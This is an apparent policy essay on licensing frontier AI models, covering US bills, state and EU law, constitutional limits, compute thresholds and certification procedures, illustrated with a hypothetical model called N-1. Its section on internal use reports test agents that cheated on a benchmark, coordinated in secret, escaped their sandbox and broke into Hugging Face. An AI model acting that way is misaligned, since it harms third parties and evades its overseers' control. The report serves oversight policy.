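Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is unusual because it applies to internal deployment, which many of these proposals barely address. The plan is an outline with no legal force, written by the head of a company that the law would regulate.

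### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the bill that most clearly requires a deployment licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a "full-on licensing regime", under which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification.

Hashim and colleagues nevertheless rank another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, as the strongest. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced it on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain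 capability. On their account, the SAFE AI Act covers more of what Northlake does, while the MONITOR Act is stricter at the moment of release. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other provisions would start only after 18 months.

Advocacy groups have also written bills. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems, even within the developer's own offices, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Under a 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, independent auditors would certify the safeguards, and a new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more before issuing a deployment permit. The group's 2025 version, published as *Model Legislation*, combines permits with hardware monitoring.

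| Proposal | If Northlake has done its part and officials stay silent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | It may release N-1 after testing and notice, unless regulations set a wait | Dead since January 2025 |
| S. 2938 | It may release N-1 once it is in the programme | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| S. 5061 | It may release N-1 after 21 days | Introduced; not law |
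| FRONTIER Act (July text) | It may release N-1 with a published report | Since revised; not law |
| Senate draft | It may release N-1 | Under negotiation in September; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | It may release N-1 only after government tests | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | It must wait for approval | New Senate bill; not law |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | It may release N-1 only after independent tests | Advocacy group's proposal |

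The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of any bill that has not passed by then will have to introduce it again.

### State laws and the EU AI Act

American states have so far relied on publication requirements rather than licences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report when they deploy a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Violations can cost $1 million each. Northlake doesn't need anyone's approval under this law to deploy a model. New York's legislature went further in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

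California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources those customers were using to train or run models. In that respect, SB 1047 would have required more of Harbor Cloud than S. 5616 did.

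A federal law could override the state rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. In the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill's sponsors named the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill would also have barred states from requiring developers to obtain certification or other approval before releasing a model, which would have ruled out a state deployment licence. But none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December, including the revised FRONTIER Act, overrides stronger state laws.

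The European Union already has the power to block a model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and N-1 used twelve times that. Northlake would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it would. It would then have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, but it would not need approval to launch.

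Under Article 93, however, the Commission can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers from August 2026. It does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, whereas the Commerce Secretary would have to under the FRONTIER Act. It can also examine the model itself through an API or with access to source code. But the AI Act does not require compute providers to check whether the Commission has restricted a model.

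### Whether a licence is a prior restraint on speech

In the United States, opponents of AI licensing can argue that it violates the First Amendment, an argument that makers of medicines and aircraft do not have. A rule that makes people get official permission before they speak is a "prior restraint", and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. If publishing a model's weights is speech, requiring a deployment licence first would be a prior restraint.

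The best precedent for opponents of licensing concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required him to get an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set them no firm deadline and gave applicants no proper access to a court. The precedent is weaker than people often assume, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

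Supporters of licensing reply that weights are not much like source code. A programmer can read Bernstein's program, but nobody can read N-1's 500 billion numbers, which have an effect only when a machine runs them. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), another appeals court let regulators require registration from a company selling software that told commodity traders when to buy and sell. Customers were meant to follow the signals mechanically, so the court saw no exchange of ideas to protect. The comparison is stronger for an N-1 that operates a computer by itself than for one that answers questions about history, because people read those answers and think about them. Researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can study them, which is communication of a kind. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

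Even if weights are speech, the government can argue that it is regulating their function rather than their content. An appeals court accepted this argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), upholding an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Judges apply a less strict test to such rules, asking whether they serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court used that test to uphold the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned.

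The distinction is easier to defend for hacking, where the model itself can break into a server, than for biology, where the danger lies in information such as how to grow a pathogen. A test for the biological danger has to look at what the model says. A required pass mark for political content, like the one in China's filing system, would almost certainly fail in court. The short list of weapons and cyber risks in S. 5616 was sensible policy, and it would also have made the licensing requirement easier to defend in court.

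The Supreme Court has also set procedural requirements for licensing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state law requiring a censor's approval for films, it held that the censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and get the dispute before a judge promptly. It later relaxed these requirements for permits that have nothing to do with content, such as permits for rallies in a park, but still required clear standards and access to a court. S. 5616 set no special route to court, and a developer that lost its review and used the internal appeal could have waited 185 days for a final answer. The FRONTIER Act is faster, but it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except for claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority is itself unconstitutional. If judges considered the release of N-1 to be speech,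 they would probably object to that bar first.

The strength of the objection also depends on how Northlake deploys the model. The objection is weak when Northlake runs N-1 to write its own software, stronger when it sells answers to the public, who have a right to receive information, and strongest when it publishes the weights. This is inconvenient for a licensing authority, because publishing weights is the one form of deployment it can never reverse. A law could cover published weights and hosted models in separate sections, so that a court could strike down the rule on weights and leave the rule on hosted models in force.

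Informal pressure on compute providers would be harder to defend in court than a statute. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into cutting off a customer to punish or suppress the customer's speech. If an official merely hinted that Harbor Cloud should drop N-1, Northlake could sue on that basis.

Courts can also block milder laws under the First Amendment. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content, because it compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A requirement to report only test results is safer because it is closer to the factual disclosures that courts usually allow.

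### Administrative-law risks

A US agency could not easily create a licensing requirement under its existing powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, and the power to require permission to release frontier models would very likely qualify. Even if Congress passed a new statute, judges would interpret it themselves, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended their deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark for verifiers is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to calculate that for N-1, so Congress would do well to state plainly that the agency chooses the method.

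The agency must also explain each refusal and support it with evidence. That is hard when the tests are classified, like those under Executive Order 14409, because Northlake cannot answer evidence it has not seen. The FRONTIER Act addresses this fairly well on paper, since the Secretary would have to show Northlake all the information behind the order at the hearing and prove that the information was adequate. The Act does less to keep politics out of the decision, because the Secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but may overrule that official.

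Penalties raise a smaller problem. S. 5616 required the under secretary to issue fines without going to court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud without a jury trial. A court might not extend this ruling to a new duty to test AI models, but the FRONTIER Act avoids the risk by having the Attorney General sue to collect penalties.

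A licensing law would also give work to private firms, and the Constitution limits how much public power they can hold. Courts accept private help when an agency supervises it and makes the final decision. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act stays within that limit because it can only refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, which it must do within 72 hours. A statute that let a private evaluator's bad result keep N-1 off the market by itself would be easier to challenge in court. The same reasoning favours limiting Harbor Cloud to looking up the authority's decision, which is clerical work. Requiring it to judge whether N-1 is safe enough to run would make a private company the regulator of its own customers.

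## Which models, developers and uses need a licence

Before Northlake can apply for a licence, it has to know whether the law covers N-1. Legislators can base coverage on the amount of computation used in training, the model's capabilities in tests, the developer's size, or an authority's decision to name a particular model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any such threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

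### Counting the operations

Training compute became the usual trigger in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls that figure a standard for additional scrutiny. It argues that the burden is light because only a few companies can train at this scale, and only once or twice a year.

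The main advantage of this trigger is that Northlake can work out N-1's total before training starts. Regulators could also track the chips and electricity that large training runs need, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out, and could roughly predict how much more capable the next model would be.

By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training N-1 took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifth above the common threshold of 10²⁶. If Northlake had stopped at 33 trillion tokens, N-1 would have fallen just below the threshold. The rule of thumb counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. N-1 uses all of its parameters, but many recent models use a small fraction of theirs. A version of N-1 that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would not need a licence under that threshold.

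Suppose Northlake now trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of N-1's output, a technique called distillation. The small model may keep much of N-1's capability, but training it takes only 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its weights would fill about 60 gigabytes, so it could run on a single data-centre chip. Generating the 40 trillion tokens with N-1 takes another 4 × 10²⁵ operations, at about two per token for each of N-1's parameters.

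| What the law counts | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training N-1 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Training the small model | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Training the small model and writing its training text | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises several questions about compute thresholds, including whether the writing counts, how to count a run that fails and restarts from an earlier copy, and what "training" means for a model that keeps learning after its release. A law can answer all of these, but companies near the threshold will choose their methods to suit the answers. Officials would also mostly have to rely on the developer's own figure for total compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the regimes it examined has an independent technical way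 to verify such figures.

People also disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals for international agreements that set thresholds for training compute. Two would have banned the training of N-1, and the other two would have allowed it under licensing or monitoring. Only the strictest proposal, which prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations, would have stopped the small model.

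### How well compute still tracks capability

The best statistical evidence for the compute trigger comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. A regulator who wanted to find the most capable models of that period could have started with the largest training runs.

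Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only about a third of the differences. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency made 41 times better use of their compute than models at the 10th. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, models with that ability can eventually be trained below a compute threshold fixed in law.

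The data also end just as companies were changing how they improved models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training.

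Developers can also improve a model's performance after training, by having it generate longer reasoning or make many attempts at a problem. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes heavy use of inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the thresholds Ansari reviews attach no duties to inference.

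The strongest evidence against the 10²⁶ line appeared in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that some of these models had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line. Even so, a 10²⁶ rule would have exempted some of the most capable models in the world while requiring a licence for N-1.

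The same threshold may also come to cover too many models. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 models to 80, and it didn't count fine-tuned versions separately. If the forecast is roughly right, an authority could end up licensing dozens of inefficient models while efficient and more dangerous ones need no licence.

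A law that lets officials change the licensing threshold should let them lower it as well as raise it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ figure, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only a power to increase the thresholds. That made sense when the main fear was burdening too many firms, but after McCandlish's disclosure, a power to lower the compute threshold looks more useful.

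Compute is still a good reason to test a model, because developers know the figure early and can calculate it easily. But it is not enough on its own to justify requiring a licence or exempting a developer from one.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Under a capability trigger, whether a model needs a licence depends directly on what it can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software and exploiting them. Developers already sort their models this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability both in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A compute threshold might well have separated Luna, the cheapest of the three to run, from the flagship, Sol. A capability trigger would also cover Northlake's small model if it had kept N-1's skill at hacking.

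But Northlake cannot know what N-1 can do until training is well advanced, and by then its staff may already be using early versions. Testers can miss an ability that only appears when someone gives the model better tools or more time to think. They can also wrongly classify a model as dangerous because it answers exam questions about pathogens, when it would be little practical help in a laboratory.

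Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem in the incentives. If finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one, and the public currently relies on developers to look. The obvious remedy is to require testing for every model above a fairly low compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, and have someone other than the developer check the results. A developer could then no longer avoid the licence by not looking, though it could still train below the lower threshold, as Northlake did with its small model.

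In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower loss means a better model. Unlike a limit on the number of operations, a limit on loss would take account of efficient training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan thought it a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds and is easy to game, and because such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Those objections apply at least as strongly to a licensing threshold, since a company would have more to gain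 by avoiding it.

### Naming a model

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's automatic threshold. It considers factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results, the kinds of data it handles and how many businesses use it. A panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention.

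*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the automatic threshold. The paper's argument rests on ESM3's advanced performance at protein design and on the Act's criteria, which expressly mention biological sequences. A threshold designed for chatbots misses models like ESM3, though whether ESM3 counts as "general-purpose" is open to dispute.

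Designation would also suit Northlake's small model, but only if the authority knew the model existed. Officials might not hear about it until hours after its release, which would be too late if the weights were open. The danger is practical because, according to Epoch AI, it takes less than a year for frontier capabilities to reach open models that run on a personal computer. The unpublished US review framework would not help either, because it reportedly exempts open-weight models.

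Designation also gives officials more discretion than a numerical threshold does, and so more room for favouritism. The authority should therefore have to publish its criteria, give its reasons and hear the developer before it designates a model. Designation works best as a supplement to an automatic trigger, for the few models that the trigger misses.

### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the rules depend on the developer rather than on its models. Their sample definition covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can measure this spending, developers know in advance whether the definition covers them, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

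Advocates of regulating AI developers, rather than individual models, compare developers with banks. Regulators supervise banks because a change in a bank's conduct can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas they approve medicines individually because a medicine changes little after it leaves the factory. On this view, some of an AI developer's risks have nothing to do with any one model, such as a spy among the staff or a stolen training method. Others come from models in combination. A highly capable agent might lack dangerous biological knowledge that a weaker model at the same company has, and testing either one alone would miss what they could do together.

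A rule based on the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major capability it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, instead of filing for each release. Companies might split up to stay under $1 billion, but courts and regulators have long experience treating firms under common control as one.

The gap is among developers that spend less. Training N-1 would cost around $170 million, assuming rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour running at 40% of their top speed. Northlake would be covered only if its other research took its spending past $1 billion. A lower threshold would cover Northlake, but also large companies that spend heavily on AI without producing anything dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well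 behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. The legal research group LawAI makes the more basic objection that the most advanced models are a special case because of their own characteristics, not those of their creators, who vary a good deal.

Compute providers also need licence entries for particular model files so that they can refuse one of a company's models and run another. Harbor Cloud could easily check that Northlake holds a company licence, since it already knows who pays the bill, but that check would pass everything Northlake ran, including a model that had failed every test.

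The two approaches can be combined fairly well. A company's spending could determine whether it must admit inspectors and report every model above the lower compute line to the authority. Test results or a designation could then determine which of those models need a licence. The rules would also cover smaller companies whenever they trained a model above that line. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think mixed triggers are worth considering. The FRONTIER Act uses one in its middle tier, which covers developers of models above 10²⁶ if they have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The Act's weakness is that every tier requires a company to have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶, so a rich developer with efficient methods could fall outside them all.

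### What Northlake may not do without a licence

Once N-1 is a covered model, the law must also define which act needs permission. "Deployment" is too vague by itself. In S. 5616 it meant giving access to the model outside the developer's custody, while China's rules apply when a service opens to the public.

A workable definition of deployment would require Northlake to get a licence before it publishes N-1's weights, gives anyone outside the company access to the model, or uses it for work inside the company. Testing would not need a licence but would have its own conditions.

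The licence requirement should apply before public release, so that it covers limited previews. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and planned to give vetted organisations versions with fewer safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Preview users may therefore have access to more dangerous abilities than the public will later. If the law ignored previews, Northlake could also call its service a preview for a year and let in thousands of customers. But banning previews outright would keep N-1 from the outsiders best placed to find its faults. The authority could instead grant a provisional licence that names the recipients, the version and an end date, and Harbor Cloud could check that licence. The testing exemption would cover evaluators working under contract.

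Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for some purpose, also complicates counting compute. If a law firm fine-tunes N-1 on a billion tokens of contracts, the extra training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²¹ operations, about one part in 40,000 of the original. If the law adds this to N-1's own total, the firm's version becomes a covered model, along with thousands like it. Counting only the extra training would exempt them all, even a version fine-tuned to remove N-1's refusals, which takes very little compute.

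As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat anyone who modifies a model as a new developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For N-1, that is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a malicious user would need. A better rule would be for Northlake's licence to cover customers' versions as long as they run on its service behind its safeguards. Anyone who takes a version elsewhere would need a separate licence. The certificate would set out when Northlake's own changes to N-1 require a new licence. The small distilled model is a new set of weights rather than an altered copy, so the law would have to expressly require any model trained mainly on a covered model's output to at least go through the same tests.

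### Internal use and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many observers called the break-in a warning shot. The incident is a good test of any rule that begins at public release, because it happened during testing.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, though it could install software through an internal store called Artifactory. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens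 of thousands of agents from 8 July. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat.

About 1,200 agents found one another through Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. From 11 July, around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) says they used stolen credentials and unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. METR, an independent evaluator that examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark scored them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and went to the police before it knew whose agents they were.

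Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, the day after the test began. The other did most of the damage, and OpenAI later said it was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. A licence required only for public release would not have applied to the prototype. It would have applied to Sol, but the reviewers would have assessed the customer version with its safeguards, not what Sol might do without them in OpenAI's own laboratory.

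The authority wants test results before it decides on a licence, and nobody can test a model without running it. So the incident does not show that Northlake should need a full licence before it runs N-1 at all. The law can instead attach conditions to testing. Northlake would tell the authority when a model crossed the lower compute line, keep dangerous tests off any network that leads to the internet, watch the agents while they worked, be able to stop them, and report anything unexpected. These conditions should start during training, because agents also act during reinforcement learning.

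Such conditions might well have helped. An inspector reading the plans might have believed, as OpenAI did, that the test environment was isolated. But OpenAI had two earlier warnings, according to the technical report it published in August. Agents had used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. A duty to report would have given the authority a reason to ask questions before 8 July. OpenAI also says in the report that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement after the event, but it suggests that the missing precaution already existed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses in which a model has tools.

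After testing, ordinary internal work should need a licence too. A developer that uses thousands of copies of N-1 to write its software and run its experiments exposes its own systems, and possibly other people's, to much the same risks as the test did, but for months rather than days. An internal licence could be quicker to get than a public one and could allow weaker refusals for trained staff, in return for closer monitoring. The compute provider would find testing harder to handle than licensed use of either kind, because N-1's weights change throughout training and Harbor Cloud has no fixed hash to look up until Northlake settles on a version.

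## From application to decision

Once the law covers N-1, Northlake needs a decision, so the law must say who tests the model, who rules on the results and how long they may take. The most detailed published procedure is in *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. The licensing authority would be a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, and the procedure would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because the procedure starts before training, it combines a development licence with a deployment licence.

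### Five phases and their gates

Each of the five phases ends at a "gate", where Northlake has to stop until the authority lets it through.

In the first phase, ideation, Northlake talks informally with officials while it is still choosing a design. It then reports how much computation it plans to use. Most developers go no further because their models fall below the threshold. However, officials may keep a model in the process if it falls just short or has an unusual design.

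Before training, the authority appoints a board of senior officials and independent machine-learning experts to follow N-1 until the licensing decision. Northlake applies to the board for a training authorisation. The application describes the model and its planned uses, states how many operations each stage of training will take, and shows that the data centres can protect the weights from theft. It lists the safety measures for the training period, which should be strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than Northlake expects. It also includes forecasts of how capable N-1 will be at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

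The board examines these forecasts most closely, because they determine how much security and safety work it will demand. Northlake pays for protection it doesn't need if it guesses too high, and the board may pause training if it guesses too low. This gives Northlake a good reason to be honest, but developers can forecast a model's average error much better than a particular skill such as hacking.

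The training authorisation names the data centres or compute providers that Northlake may use. Harbor Cloud has no fixed hash to look up during training, but it could at least check that the authorisation names it and that the job stays within the permitted number of operations.

During training, officials inspect the sites and compare each checkpoint with the forecast. The board could halt the run if, a third of the way through, N-1 already matched the world's best models and was still improving fast. Meanwhile, the authority and Northlake write the certification basis, which is an agreed list of the requirements N-1 must meet, and a plan of the tests that will show whether it meets them. Planning during the months of training saves time compared with the usual process for medicines, which go through these stages one after another.

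Northlake then runs the tests and submits the results, with an argument for each requirement that no single test can settle. The FAA calls this step "showing compliance" and the regulator's verification "finding compliance". If the board is unconvinced on some point, Northlake can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a more limited licence. The last option may often be the cheapest. If fine-tuning could remove N-1's safeguards, for example, Northlake could drop its plan to publish the weights and apply to offer the model only over the internet.

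To complete this phase, Northlake needs a "model deployment card", which amounts to a deployment licence. The card sets the conditions under which Northlake may deploy N-1, and any other deployment is illegal. The conditions can include emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring, and security at every data centre that serves the model. In the last phase, after deployment, Northlake retests N-1 as new techniques for getting more out of models appear, reports incidents and near misses, and admits inspectors. The authority can fine Northlake or suspend or revoke its permission.

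### What aircraft and drug approval can teach

An aircraft regulator can work from a list because its requirements are specific. One FAA rule requires emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with new features, including 32 for the Airbus A380. The list is based on decades of crashes that showed engineers what can go wrong. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has comparable experience of frontier AI, and that a model might satisfy every item on a list and still cause harm in a way nobody had foreseen.

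Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell develop this objection in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that a drug is a fixed substance, while an AI model is hard to define as a product because several companies may build on it and change what it does. Regulators cannot estimate the probability of harms they cannot describe, and some of those harms could spread far beyond the people who chose to use the model. Carpenter and Ezell remain open to approval regulation, but they want governments to learn from milder rules and better tests first. They also acknowledge that approval gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would.

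Drug approval in the United States has its origins in a 1937 poisoning. The S.E. Massengill company had tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, which affected sales, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left. No agency could collect the copies of an AI model's weights file in this way.

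The requirements for N-1 could be broad principles or detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with broad principles, such as that a frontier system should be safe and secure, while regulators closely oversee how developers apply them. More specific rules would follow as officials learned. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation rests on several assumptions, including that developers can cope with the uncertainty and that officials are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

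That is sensible advice for an authority that everyone trusts, but one under political pressure could use a broad principle to refuse almost anything. The certification basis addresses this by letting the law state principles while requiring the board to turn them into a specific list of requirements for N-1 before it sees the final results. The board could add a requirement later only if the tests revealed something new, and it would have to give its reasons in writing.

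### Who tests and who decides

Northlake knows N-1 better than anyone else. It has the weights, the chips and the engineers who can get the most out of the model, so it can run tests that an outsider would take weeks to set up. But it also wants N-1 to pass. *Certified Safe* would leave most of the testing to the developer, as the FAA does, and have officials watch some tests and repeat others. The officials would have full access to the weights and some private tests of their own, and they would not tell Northlake in advance which results they meant to check.

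Such checks can fail even in aviation. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's record, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people killed when Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the design after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and key officials did not know that Boeing had made a flight-control system more powerful during development. An AI authority that let Northlake test N-1 would face the same risk if Northlake changed the model between the test and the decision.

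A government institute has no product to sell and can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have been more productive. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This could be partly because CAISI's findings stay inside the government.

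Government testers who are independent of the industry may still not be independent of the president. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Democrats are not the only ones concerned. The office of Republican Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House about reports of that order.

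The third possibility is a government-accredited private firm. It can pay higher salaries than a government institute and hire faster, and a president cannot dismiss its staff. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that such firms might become rubber stamps because the developers they audit would pay them, and that private firms have more trouble getting classified information.

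The payment problem has a fairly simple remedy. Northlake could pay a fixed fee to the authority, which would choose the verifier and pay it the same amount whatever it found. Northlake then could not reward a lenient verifier with more work or drop a strict one.

The industry may also set the standards itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that under a White House accord with six frontier developers, the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Its members would know the technology very well, but six of the companies being tested would have a say in how hard the tests were. The organisation could usefully draft test methods, but it should not decide whether a rival may release a model.

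A government institute and private verifiers can share the work of controlling releases, although Sexton treats them as alternatives. Northlake would run the full set of tests. A verifier would check its procedures and repeat the routine tests, and the government institute would run the classified ones. The licensing authority alone would decide, which avoids the constitutional difficulty of giving public power to a private firm. One reason to keep the institute separate from the authority is that developers may speak more freely to testers who cannot refuse them a licence. Developers give AISI their unreleased models even though it has no direct regulatory powers.

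### When a deadline passes

American drug law has at different times treated the regulator's silence as approval and as refusal. Under the 1938 act that followed the Massengill deaths, a company that filed evidence of its drug's safety could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The agency could extend the period, but it had to act to keep a drug off the market.

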